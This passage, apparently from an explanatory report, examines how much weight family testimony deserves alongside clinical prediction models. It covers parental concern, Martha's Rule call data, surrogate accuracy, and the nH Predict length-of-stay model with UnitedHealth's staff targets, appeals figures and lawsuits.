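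A parent's lack of worry is even weaker evidence. The adjusted ratio is about 0.9, which leaves a 2% risk almost unchanged. The percentages also imply that about half of the children who went to intensive care had a caregiver who never reported concern. *The role of healthcare providers and caregivers in monitoring critically ill children*, a study of a hospital in Malawi, warns that relying too much on caregivers can harm patients, because a caregiver with little medical knowledge may be slow to report breathing distress or convulsions.

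Parents' ratings did less well in an English emergency department. In *Capturing Parents' Perspectives of Child Wellness* (Albutt, Roland and colleagues, 2021), nurses asked how 407 children were feeling, on a five-point scale from very poor to very good. Parents usually answered, though some older children may have answered for themselves. The ratings correlated only weakly with a warning score based mainly on vital signs (r = 0.19) and did not predict which children the hospital admitted. Parents rated 19 of the 168 children with a warning score of zero as "very poorly". Two of the 19 went to a short-stay unit, and the hospital later discharged both.

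According to the paper's text, parents rated children with higher warning scores as more unwell, but its table shows the opposite, perhaps because the column headings are in reverse order. If they are, the 19 children should be 16, which is still about one in ten.

The two studies used different questions. Almost every parent in an emergency department thinks the child is unwell, so asking how the child feels may not distinguish the few who are seriously ill from the rest. The Monash question is about change, which parents are better able to judge. Most of the English children were also only mildly ill, and nurses asked once, on arrival, before anyone had much time to notice a change.

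### Questions for relatives of confused patients

Researchers have measured the accuracy of some questions about change by comparing families' answers with a specialist's diagnosis. These questions are most useful for delirium, a sudden confusion that often signals physical illness, and for dementia, which develops over years. A confused patient can't give a reliable account of either.

The Single Question in Delirium asks a relative or friend whether the patient has been more confused lately. Sands and colleagues tested it on cancer patients in *Single Question in Delirium (SQiD)* (2010), using a psychiatrist's interview as the reference standard. The answer was yes for four of the five patients with delirium and no for ten of the 14 without it. A yes therefore had a likelihood ratio of 2.8, but because so few patients had delirium, the 95% confidence interval for the question's sensitivity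 runs from 28% to 99%.

There is much more data for dementia. In the Informant Questionnaire on Cognitive Decline in the Elderly (IQCODE), someone who has known the patient for ten years compares the patient's abilities now with those ten years ago, such as remembering recent conversations or handling money. Harrison, Fearon and colleagues (2015) combined 13 studies of the questionnaire in hospitals and specialist clinics for a Cochrane review. Of the people with dementia, 91% tested positive, and of those without it, 66% tested negative. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and a negative result about 0.14.

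On a ward where 30% of older patients have dementia, a positive result raises a patient's probability of dementia to just over half, and a negative result lowers it to about 6%. Unlike in the Monash study, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one, probably because the relative considers a list of abilities instead of giving a general impression.

Measured accuracy is an average over informants, some of whom are less reliable than others. Jorm, who developed the questionnaire, reported in a 2004 review that scores are affected by the informant's own depression or anxiety and by the quality of their relationship with the patient. A doctor who doubts one relative's answers can ask another relative the same questions.

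### Relatives' predictions of survival

A relative's opinion about prognosis is a prediction, so researchers can score it like a doctor's. In *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis*, White, Ernecoff and colleagues (2016) asked 229 relatives and other decision-makers for 174 patients in four American intensive care units, along with 99 physicians, to estimate each patient's chance of leaving hospital alive. Seventy-five of the patients (43%) died.

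The relatives' estimates had a c-statistic of 0.74, which is much better than guessing but worse than the physicians' 0.83. Both figures probably overstate somewhat how much each group knew. The relatives had usually talked to the physicians, so part of their accuracy came from the physicians. Where physicians withdrew life support, their predictions may have been self-fulfilling.

In 122 of the 229 cases (53%), the relative's and the physician's estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points. To test the usual assumption that the relatives had misunderstood the physician, the researchers also asked each relative to guess the physician's estimate. A wrong guess showed a misunderstanding, and relatives whose own estimate differed from their guess were knowingly disagreeing.

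| Reason for the difference | Cases |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding and disagreement | 65 |
| Misunderstanding only | 38 |
| Disagreement only | 7 |
| Missing data | 12 |

Explaining the prognosis again could help with the misunderstandings, but in at least 72 cases the relative's own view also differed from what they thought the doctor believed. The researchers interviewed 71 relatives who were more optimistic than the physician. The most common reason, which 34 gave, was a need to stay hopeful for the patient's sake. Strengths in the patient that the doctor did not know about were cited by 24, and religious belief by 19. Some relatives gave more than one reason.

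A relative's hope is not evidence about whether the patient will survive. She may put the chance of survival at 80% because a lower number feels like giving up, even if she privately expects less. A doctor who wants to know what she actually expects could ask what she is preparing for.

Some claims about a patient's hidden strengths may be true. If a wife says that her husband is strong, the doctor can ask what he could do a month ago. "He cycled to work every day" describes his usual state, which is information that a model using only his age and diagnoses may lack. "He has never given up on anything" is much weaker evidence, because most families in an intensive care unit could say something similar.

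White and colleagues compared relatives with physicians but did not establish whether adding a relative's estimate to a physician's improves the prediction. Their result is a reason to give a relative's opinion little weight and to ask for the observation behind it, but not to ignore relatives, because a less accurate predictor can still add information.

### Home, support and wishes

Facts about home matter most for predictions of how long a patient will need care. A model's inputs may include the fact that a 79-year-old man lives with his wife, which usually shortens a stay. They probably don't include the fact that she has a bad back and can't help him out of a chair. Relatives are often the only people who know such details, and a therapist can check much of what they report in one visit.

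Relatives are more likely to be mistaken when they describe what they will do. A son who promises to stay with his mother may mean two nights when she needs six weeks. A family also has a reason to stress the difficulties if they think the hospital is sending a patient home too early, or to play them down if they badly want him home. The doctor should ask who will be there, on which days, and what happens if that person falls ill, because specific answers are easier to check than general assurances.

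When relatives report the patient's wishes, they are also predicting what the patient would choose. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that gave patients and their relatives the same hypothetical scenarios. Relatives predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them as surrogate or had already discussed treatment preferences with them.

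Relatives will be wrong about nearly one in three of a patient's treatment choices. If the patient can speak for herself, even briefly, her own answer should come first, followed by anything she has written down. When neither exists, a relative's report may still be the best evidence available. The doctor can make it more useful by asking what the patient said and what she was talking about, since a remark about a neighbour's last months with cancer may not apply to a week on a ventilator for pneumonia.

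### Three ways to use testimony

Hospitals can use a family's testimony as an input to a model, a trigger for a review, or grounds for overriding the model. The same statement from a relative has a different effect in each case.

| Use | What the report does | Who decides how much it counts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model input | Changes the score | The developers, in advance, for all patients | The details disappear, and staff never ask some families |
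| Trigger for review | Brings a clinician to the bedside | The clinician who reviews the patient | Unnecessary reviews, and families who don't know they can call |
| Grounds for override | Changes the decision | The treating clinician, or whoever controls exceptions | A wrong decision based on a weak or mistaken report |

### Testimony as a model input

Paediatric early warning scores turn a child's vital signs into points, and a high total prompts staff to check more often or call for help. Saron and colleagues note that only a few also give points for parental concern. The score in Albutt and colleagues' study includes the nurse's impression of how concerned the parents are, so the parents' concern affects the score only if the nurse notices it.

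When a parent's concern is an input to the model, every parent's yes counts the same, so a confident, well-spoken father can't move the score further than a frightened teenage mother can. If the developers estimate the input's weight from data, it will also allow for the overlap between parents' concern and vital signs. But a checkbox records "she feels a bit hot" and "she doesn't recognise me" as the same answer.

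Someone also has to record the testimony before the model can use it. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* covers 12 adults who seriously deteriorated in two hospitals in 2019. Only one had a relative's concern recorded in the case notes. A model trained on notes like these would treat most families as unconcerned, even though staff may not have asked them or may not have written down what they said. It would also have no family testimony for patients without visitors.

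CONCERN, an American warning system for adult patients, works without anyone having to report a worry. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check vital signs more often than the schedule requires and to add more comments to the chart. CONCERN uses these patterns to estimate the patient's risk and shows the result to the care team.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) tested CONCERN in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, a trial in two American health systems. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use CONCERN or continue with usual care, and followed 60,893 hospital stays over a year. At any given time, patients in the CONCERN units had a risk of death about 36% lower than patients in the other units. They also had shorter stays, but a 25% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The teams may have recognised deterioration sooner and moved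 patients while treatment could still help.

This is stronger evidence than the Monash study because the researchers assigned the system at random and measured whether patients did better. But the trial compared a whole warning system with usual care, so it does not show how much the nurses' unease added to their other information. It also tested nurses' concern, not families'. If a daughter's remark leads a nurse to check on the patient more often, the remark may reach the model indirectly, and a doctor who has also heard the daughter could count it twice.

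### Martha's Rule and testimony as a trigger

Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in an English hospital. Staff had not responded to her family's concerns that she was getting worse, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Martha's Rule, which hospitals in England began to introduce in 2024, lets families get another team to look at the patient.

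Martha's Rule has three parts. Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Staff who think colleagues are not responding to a deterioration can call for an urgent review by a different team. Patients, families and carers can call for the same review. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's guide *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) explains that callers have no right to a particular test or treatment. The family can require a clinician to examine the patient, but the clinician decides what the evidence justifies.

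Hospitals received 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), and 72% came through the family route. Acute deterioration was the reason for 32% of all calls, 29% of calls from families, 20% of calls from patients and 60% of calls from staff. Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 13% led to a transfer to intensive care or another specialist service, 45% to some other change in treatment, and 42% only to documented advice.

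NHS England's *NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the total had reached 19,177 by July 2026. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper, 5,660 of these, or about 30%, related to acute deterioration. Together, the two sets of figures imply a share of only 23% from April to July, but NHS England's index page for the data, *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026), advises against comparing releases. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse who takes such calls does report more of them about complaints and waiting times, but this is one person's experience at one organisation.

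A rate of 29% may be high enough for a family's call to trigger a review. If each review takes an hour, a hospital spends about three and a half hours for every deterioration that a call identifies. The same rate would be a poor basis for moving patients straight to intensive care, because most of them would not need it.

### What the call figures cannot show

Hospitals also recorded whether the patient's early warning score before the call would have prompted a review anyway. It would not have in 1,816 of 2,255 calls about acute deterioration (81%). Of those 1,816, 14% led to a transfer of care and 55% to another change in treatment. NHS England concludes that hospitals are using the rule to find patients whose needs a warning score would have missed.

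The data don't fully support that conclusion, because there is no comparison group. The ward team might have made some of the same changes an hour later without a call, and a change in treatment doesn't always help the patient. The 81% is also not the share of deteriorating patients whom warning scores miss, because families usually have less reason to call when a score has prompted a review, so the calls come mostly from cases where it did not. NHS England itself urges caution and says it did not release the figures to compare ways of escalating care.

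The figures also omit everyone who did not call. There were 1,180 calls in March 2026, compared with about 1.5 million hospital admissions in a typical month. Nobody has counted how many families were worried but did not call, or how many of their relatives got worse, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for a family's call from these figures.

Some families are more likely to know about Martha's Rule than others. An interim evaluation looked at three hospitals that adopted it early and surveyed 2,047 members of the public in September 2025. According to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months*, 32% had heard of the rule, mostly through the news. People with higher education were four times as likely to know about it, and awareness was 40% higher in upper income groups. The evaluation also found barriers for people who are isolated, older or from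 ethnic minorities, and for those with cognitive impairments, poor literacy or difficulty with the language.

The call data do not show the same gap by income. Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25.8% of the calls about acute deterioration but 21.3% of hospital care episodes. The least deprived fifth accounted for 14.5% of the calls and 18.2% of the episodes. These results are compatible with the survey if hospitals tell families about the rule on the ward, or if the hospitals that joined first serve poorer areas. The figures cover only the calls that turned out to concern acute deterioration, and they don't show how many sick patients in each group had nobody to call for them.

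The Monash approach, in which staff ask everyone, puts less of the burden on families. It still depends on staff remembering to ask, and they recorded an answer for only a third of presentations. Hospitals can use both approaches, since Martha's Rule also has staff ask a daily question. Staff had asked it in 78% of the cases of acute deterioration reported from June 2025 to March 2026, and it prompted the call in about a quarter of those.

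### Testimony as grounds for an override

Testimony needs to be stronger to justify an override than to justify a review, because an override changes the patient's care without another examination. Suppose a hospital moves children to a high-dependency unit when their risk of needing intensive care reaches 5%. With the ratio of 1.5 from the Monash figures, a parent's worry raises a 4% estimate to about 6%, above the threshold. It raises a 2% estimate to only 3%, so the worry alone would justify another examination but not moving the child.

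A specific report can justify much more. If a father says that his son has not passed urine since yesterday evening, or no longer responds to his name, the doctor can check within minutes. If she confirms it, she has a clinical finding and no longer needs to decide how far to trust the father. In an emergency she may have to act before she can check, which is reasonable when the report describes something dangerous and the treatment, such as oxygen, carries little risk.

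When a score is binding, the relative's report also has to persuade whoever can grant an exception, as it did for the families who contested an American insurer's payment denials. A reviewer who never meets the patient has only the written record, so the doctor should write down the relative's own words, the time, and what the doctor found when checking the report. A reviewer can compare "wife reports that he walked to the shops until Sunday and now can't stand" with the notes and the data the model used, but can't assess "family concerned".

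## What happened when an insurer tied staff targets to predicted lengths of stay?

Medicare, the American government's health insurance for people over 65, typically pays for up to 100 days in a nursing home after a hospital stay of three days. About half of the people eligible for it join Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover them. These insurers review ongoing stays and stop paying when they judge that the patient no longer qualifies. Many hire a company named naviHealth to do the reviews. Its model, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will stay. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. The company has always described the model as a guide, but it later gave staff targets for keeping stays close to the predictions.

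### How nH Predict estimates a stay

Most of what the public knows about nH Predict comes from four articles by Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, who obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. To get a prediction, a case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's main diagnosis and other medical problems and answers questions from a menu, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, whether he can read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needs to get to the toilet. The model also uses his age and living situation.

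The software compares these answers with the records of 6 million past patients to find similar patients. Within minutes it estimates the patient's length of stay, mobility, mental capacity and need for therapy, and gives a target discharge date. Staff run it while the patient is in hospital, and again when he reaches the nursing home.

Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told the reporters that the length of a past stay depends not only on medical need but also on family support, the patient's home and what the patient can afford. Some of the 6 million patients probably went home because their cover had run out, and the model would treat their stays as normal for patients like them. naviHealth said that the database includes other Medicare Advantage members, but would not give the exact sources of the data. It also could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the model's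 accuracy, so nobody outside the company can check the model's calibration.

Several former employees nevertheless found the model helpful for understanding what a patient was likely to need. They objected to how managers used it.

### Frances Walter's 17th day

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home in June 2019 with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer issued its denial, a naviHealth medical director (a physician who reviews cases) wrote that she had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria, citing the 16.6-day estimate. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, saying she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. According to her medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the bathroom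 or push a walker without help.

Walter appealed. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the company owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, to continue her recovery.

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of 16.6 days would have been poor evidence for stopping payment on day 17, because many similar patients stay longer than the average. The estimate was also out of date by then. Medicare pays for a nursing home while the patient needs daily skilled nursing or therapy that, in practice, only a nursing home can provide, and on day 17 the staff could see whether Walter still needed that care. Living alone was only a weak reason to expect a longer stay than predicted, because it was already one of the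 model's inputs. But she still couldn't dress herself two weeks after she arrived, and a prediction made on arrival could not have used that fact.

The insurer, Security Health Plan, declined to discuss Walter's case, citing privacy law. naviHealth told the reporters that it does not use the model to decide coverage. The medical director cited the model's estimate in support of his decision, but he might have reached the same conclusion without it, so his note doesn't disprove naviHealth's statement. Walter's stay came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and before the staff targets, so neither can explain what happened to her.

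### Dolores Millam's daughter

After surgery for a broken leg, Dolores Millam entered a Wisconsin nursing home on 3 August 2020. Her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. nH Predict estimated a stay of 15 days. A couple of days after the predicted discharge date, on a Friday afternoon, she and her daughter, Holly Hennessy, received notice that her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, had stopped paying. Staff were still moving Millam with a hoist, and she needed round-the-clock help with dressing and eating.

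Hennessy decided to keep her mother in the nursing home and hope an appeal would succeed. The insurer rejected the first appeal, and an outside reviewer rejected the second because it found no medical issue that required daily skilled nursing. Hennessy says she also made about 100 phone calls to find out what had happened and where her mother could go. During those calls she heard about a legal aid agency, which took the case to a federal judge.

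Millam went home in late October with a bill of almost $40,000. In November the judge ruled that the insurer had given no good reason for the denial and should pay in full.

As far as the published account shows, Hennessy won by keeping the appeal going through two defeats and finding a lawyer, not by telling the judge something the insurer couldn't have known. The doctor's order and the therapists' notes were already in the records. Her mother, whose speech therapist had noted memory problems, would have struggled to pursue the appeal alone. When a prediction is hard to override, a patient may need a persistent relative even if the clinical evidence is on her side.

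The outside reviewer, who was independent of the insurer, agreed with the denial, which is a reason for caution. The reporters also learned of patients like Millam partly through lawyers who contest denials, so these cases do not show how often the predictions led to a bad decision.

### From a guide to a target

According to former employees, managers became stricter after UnitedHealth's Optum division took over naviHealth in 2020. Supervisors asked case managers why they were trying to extend care past the predicted date, and case managers who did so repeatedly might be told they needed retraining. In 2021, employees complained to one another that physician reviewers were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care.

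A case manager's written targets for 2022 included keeping patients' total days within 3% of the total that nH Predict had estimated. The 2023 targets reduced this to less than 1%. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the 2023 total explicitly includes "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home, and the 2022 document doesn't mention them.

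UnitedHealth disputes much of this. Its court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), gives a detailed account of how staff use the model. The table lists the claims alongside the company's responses in that filing and to the reporters.

| Subject | STAT's reporting | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted date | Managers treated it as a deadline, and case managers had to time their reviews to it | The model is a guide. It helps case managers to schedule reviews, but they set the dates by clinical judgement |
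| The 1% target | It appears in a case manager's written goals and in a presentation on staff performance | It uses company-wide data, is one of several measures, and does not apply to an individual patient's care |
| Missing the target | Staff risked discipline or dismissal | Supervisors look into the reasons, and do not judge anyone on this measure alone |
| Denials | Some physician reviewers deferred to the model over case managers who asked for more time | Physicians decide from Medicare's criteria, without relying on the model |
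| Denials after a successful appeal | Staff requested new records at once so that they could issue another denial | An obstacle to going home may have gone, or the company may disagree with the appeal decision |

The evidence for the targets is strong, because they appear in the company's own documents and its spokesperson explained the 1% figure without denying it. The evidence about how managers enforced them is weaker, because it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including her length-of-stay goal. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload.

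A training document told case managers what to say when a nursing home thought a patient was not safe to leave. They were to explain that nH Predict had compared the patient with others whose conditions were similarly severe, and then ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

Asking for such evidence is reasonable, and a doctor should do the same before overriding a prediction. But many typical patients need more days than predicted, and the scripted question is worded as if all of them were unusual. The nursing home may have nothing special to report about a patient except that they still can't walk to the bathroom.

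The general case for shorter stays was reasonable. For decades, nursing homes had made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most patients want to go home, where the risk of infection is lower. In 2022, Optum executives reported that naviHealth saved more than 20% on each episode of care, but that figure doesn't show how much of the saving came from cutting days that patients didn't need.

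### What a 1% target asks of a case manager

NaviHealth applied the 1% margin to the total stay for a group of patients. In Ross and Herman's example, ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for up to 101 days in all. That sounds more achievable than a 1% margin for each patient, which almost nobody could have met.

Suppose that each of the ten patients is predicted to stay ten days, and one of them needs 16 extra days of intravenous antibiotics. An association of nursing homes reported a real case like this to the Senate. If the other nine stay exactly as long as predicted, the total is 116 days. To bring the total down to 101, those nine have to leave after an average of 8.3 days instead of ten, a combined 15 days early, even though they are recovering no faster. So even if no manager applies the target to an individual, one patient's complication becomes a reason to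 shorten other patients' stays.

Short stays can have the opposite effect. If a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days goes back to hospital on day 3, and the total includes only those three days, the case manager gains 14 days to use for other patients, so the relapse would help her meet the target.

A case manager can also miss the target by chance. Suppose she has 100 patients, nH Predict correctly predicts that such patients need 17 days on average, and the standard deviation is 8 days. Her expected total is 1,700 days, and the target allows 1,717. If the stays are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 8 × √100, or 80 days. The target is only about a fifth of a standard deviation above the expected total, so she will exceed it about 42% of the time.

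| Number of patients | Chance of missing a 1% target | Chance of missing a 3% target |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 46% | 37% |
| 100 | 42% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 2% |
| 6,000 | 5% | Almost none |

The first row matches the caseload of a case manager whom the reporters watched at work, which had recently risen to 40 patients. Even if the model were right on average and she did everything right, whether she met the target in any one round of patients would be close to a coin toss. Over thousands of patients the variation mostly averages out, so a 1% target could make sense for the whole company. The company says that it used company-wide data. But the presentation on staff performance also showed case managers' results against the 1% target month by month, and a month is a short time to accumulate patients.

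A cautious case manager can lower her risk of missing the target by sending patients home early. To have a 95% chance of meeting it with 100 patients, she would have to cut the average stay from 17 days to about 15.9, which is over a day less than the patients need if the prediction is correct.

The prediction may also be slightly wrong for her patients. If they are a little sicker in ways the model doesn't account for and need 18 days on average, her chance of missing the target rises to 85%. Her supervisor can't tell from the total whether she has sicker patients, bad luck or a habit of letting people stay too long.

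Such targets could also affect later predictions. If the shortened stays of 15.9 days were added to the database, the model would predict 15.9 days for similar patients, and the next target would be based on that shorter prediction. We don't know whether naviHealth updated nH Predict with stays it had managed.

### Whether the model was binding

No rule barred naviHealth's staff from overriding nH Predict, so the model was binding only if the consequences for staff made overrides rare. It is hard to tell whether they did, because the company has not published how many patients stayed past their predicted dates, or why.

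The company's main argument is that case managers can approve care but only physicians can deny it, and that physicians do not rely on the model. Even if this is true, the target could lead to more denials, because it gives case managers a reason not to approve more days themselves.

In an invented example, 100 patients are still in nursing homes on their predicted dates. Without a target, case managers approve more days for 70 of them and send the other 30 cases to a physician, who denies 60% of them, or 18. With a target, the case managers approve only 20 and send 80. If the physician still denies 60%, denials rise to 48, even though he has never looked at the prediction and has not become stricter. A careful physician would approve more of the stronger cases that now reach him, so the number of denials depends on how closely physicians review each case.

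The physician reviewers may not always have looked closely at the cases. UnitedHealth Group's filing lists a current staff of about 2,000 case managers and 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 to one. When staff complained in 2021 about a physician who kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor answered that the physician was not necessarily reading everything the staff wrote. A senior manager told STAT that the company trains physicians to read all the documents in a case and that it was not aware of the complaint.

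The model seems to have been nearly binding for case managers, who had to explain departures from it and risked lower performance ratings when they made them. The evidence about physicians is thinner, and consists mainly of cases like Walter's and the recollections of staff who disagreed with the physicians. The company has agreed to give the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over nH Predict documents showing that it does not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approve or deny.

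### What the appeals show

The "90% error rate" that many people associate with nH Predict comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges "upon information and belief" that insurers or judges reverse over 90% of denials on appeal, meaning that the plaintiffs believe this but have not yet proved it. As the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, the percentage covers only the denials that patients challenged. It is not the share of all denials that were wrong, let alone the share of the model's predictions that were wrong.

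The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, citing a study of a different kind of insurance, the Affordable Care Act marketplace plans that people under 65 buy. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval in 2023, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, has better figures for nursing homes. The inspectors examined requests for nursing home admission in June 2024 at 19 insurers, which covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients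 and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed.

Of every 1,000 requests, the insurers denied 120. Patients appealed about 22 of these denials and won about 21. The other 98 went unchallenged, and nobody knows how many were wrong. The share of all 120 denials that were mistakes would be about 17% if those 98 were all right, and 95% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true share is probably somewhere between, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, though having a relative like Hennessy also makes an appeal more likely.

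An insurer might also reverse a denial because it has received better records, or because paying is cheaper than arguing. But the American Hospital Association reports from a companion study that insurers overturned only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation hospitals. The much higher rate for nursing homes, 95%, suggests a particular problem with insurers' first decisions on that care, and the inspectors concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients care they needed.

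naviHealth handled half of the nursing-home requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided for themselves and 9% for other contractors, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. People often cite the 97% as evidence against nH Predict, but it is weak evidence for three reasons:

- The denials were refusals to admit patients, whereas the targets concerned patients who were already in a nursing home.
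- The inspectors' summary does not mention the algorithm. UnitedHealth Group says that its case managers stopped using nH Predict for admissions in May 2023, a year before the inspectors' data, and a naviHealth employee told STAT that the practice ended that summer.
- naviHealth denied far more requests for other kinds of care. Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives rates of 73% for long-term care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals, and UnitedHealth Group says that it does not use nH Predict for either.

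A company can deny a lot of care without a prediction model. Until November 2023, naviHealth's internal rules stopped its front-line reviewers from approving nursing care for most people who already lived in a nursing home. Those requests had to go to a physician, who usually denied them, according to a current and a former employee. naviHealth rejected that description and said it sent these cases to physicians because they were complicated.

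There are figures for the number of appeals by patients whose insurers stopped paying partway through a stay, but not for the results of those appeals. Fast-track appeals against the end of rehabilitation services in Medicare Advantage rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022. Membership also grew, so the model accounts for at most part of the rise.

A high success rate would not necessarily mean that these patients got the care they needed. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022, but he received a third denial a few days after the second win and lost that appeal. The statistics would record him as winning two appeals out of three. He went home with a fever, returned to hospital the next day and spent three weeks there recovering from bacterial meningitis. His case doesn't show that a longer stay would have prevented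 the infection, but nursing home staff might have noticed it sooner.

### Rules that require an individual assessment

An American court dealt with a similar problem long before nH Predict. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge ruled that a nursing-home patient has a right to an individual assessment of the need for daily physical therapy, based on the facts of the case. If a claim might otherwise succeed, the government could not let its contractors deny it under "blanket rules" that had no legal authority.

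Toby Edelman, a lawyer who has represented Medicare patients for decades, argues that an algorithm backed by staff targets breaks this rule because the number of days is fixed before anyone assesses the patient's progress. naviHealth replies that its physicians assess every patient individually before a denial. *Fox v. Bowen* allows predictions under either view, since a therapist who assesses one patient also draws on what happened to others. But it requires the insurer to look at this patient's needs before it stops paying, and to let what it finds change the decision.

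Medicare's regulators applied the same principle to software in a rule that took effect in 2024. Insurers must decide whether care is necessary based on each patient's circumstances, and may not rely on an algorithm that leaves those circumstances out. The regulators told STAT that an insurer may use a model to help predict a length of stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician has to reassess the patient first. Medicare also covers skilled care that maintains a patient's condition, so patients do not have to be improving to qualify.

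This rule would forbid what appears to have happened to Walter if the estimate was the real reason for the denial. It does less to restrict targets, because an insurer can have a clinician reassess every patient, as the rule requires, and still rate case managers on how closely their totals match the model's. The word "alone" also permits a denial that cites the prediction along with other reasons, and an outsider can rarely tell which reason was decisive. Regulators can fine an insurer or stop it from enrolling new members, but fines are usually small for a company of this size, and enrolment bans are rare.

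Some states have passed their own laws. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a physician or another qualified health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's software must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not base its output solely on data about a group. Every clinical prediction model is built from group data, so the effect of this rule depends on how "solely" is interpreted. A model that compares a patient's diagnosis, age and mobility with those of past patients could arguably use both kinds of information, and the law doesn't specify how much weight the individual facts must have.

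State laws like California's may also have little effect on Medicare Advantage, because federal Medicare law overrides many state rules for these plans. UnitedHealth has already used this argument to defeat most of the claims in the lawsuit over nH Predict.

### The lawsuits

The families of two patients who had died, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing-home care from 1 to 20 July, then told him more days were not medically necessary. His family says his physical therapist was still noting weakness and limited movement, and that the company ended his cover without reviewing the notes. The family paid for his care until he died about a year later.

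The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court will consider whether it kept that promise.

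The case could be decided without answering what most people would like to know, which is whether the decisions were medically correct. The plaintiffs could win by showing that software made decisions the contract reserved for people, but they could lose if a physician made each decision, even if many were wrong. One of their theories of damages, set out in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), is that members paid too much for insurance that did not include the promised review. That theory does not depend on how many more days any patient needed.

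The case may still produce the missing evidence. UnitedHealth argued that case managers' performance measures were irrelevant because case managers can't deny care. In March 2026 a magistrate judge nevertheless ordered the company to hand over their evaluation and pay records, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*. The company must also hand over documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict, and name the staff involved in denials for 300 members. The judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the model's source code. She noted a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began to use naviHealth and nH Predict, but she was deciding which documents might be relevant, not whether the model had caused the increase.

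No court has yet found that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care, and the company maintains that it did not. The court also has not decided whether the families can sue on behalf of other members. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this and said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. Those dates may change, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a new defence, gave the families more time for their expert evidence, and told both sides to propose other changes to the timetable. The new defence, which responds to the claim that members overpaid, is that courts may not second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

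Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar class action. Humana says it uses software to speed up and approve requests, and that only physicians deny them. The plaintiffs include the family of Susan Hagood, an 80-year-old whose doctors recommended a long-term care hospital. Humana agreed to pay only for a nursing home, and stopped paying after two weeks, while she was still incapacitated. Her family appealed, as Walter and Hennessy had, but a judge ruled against the family.

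## How do binding scores make exceptions for individual patients?

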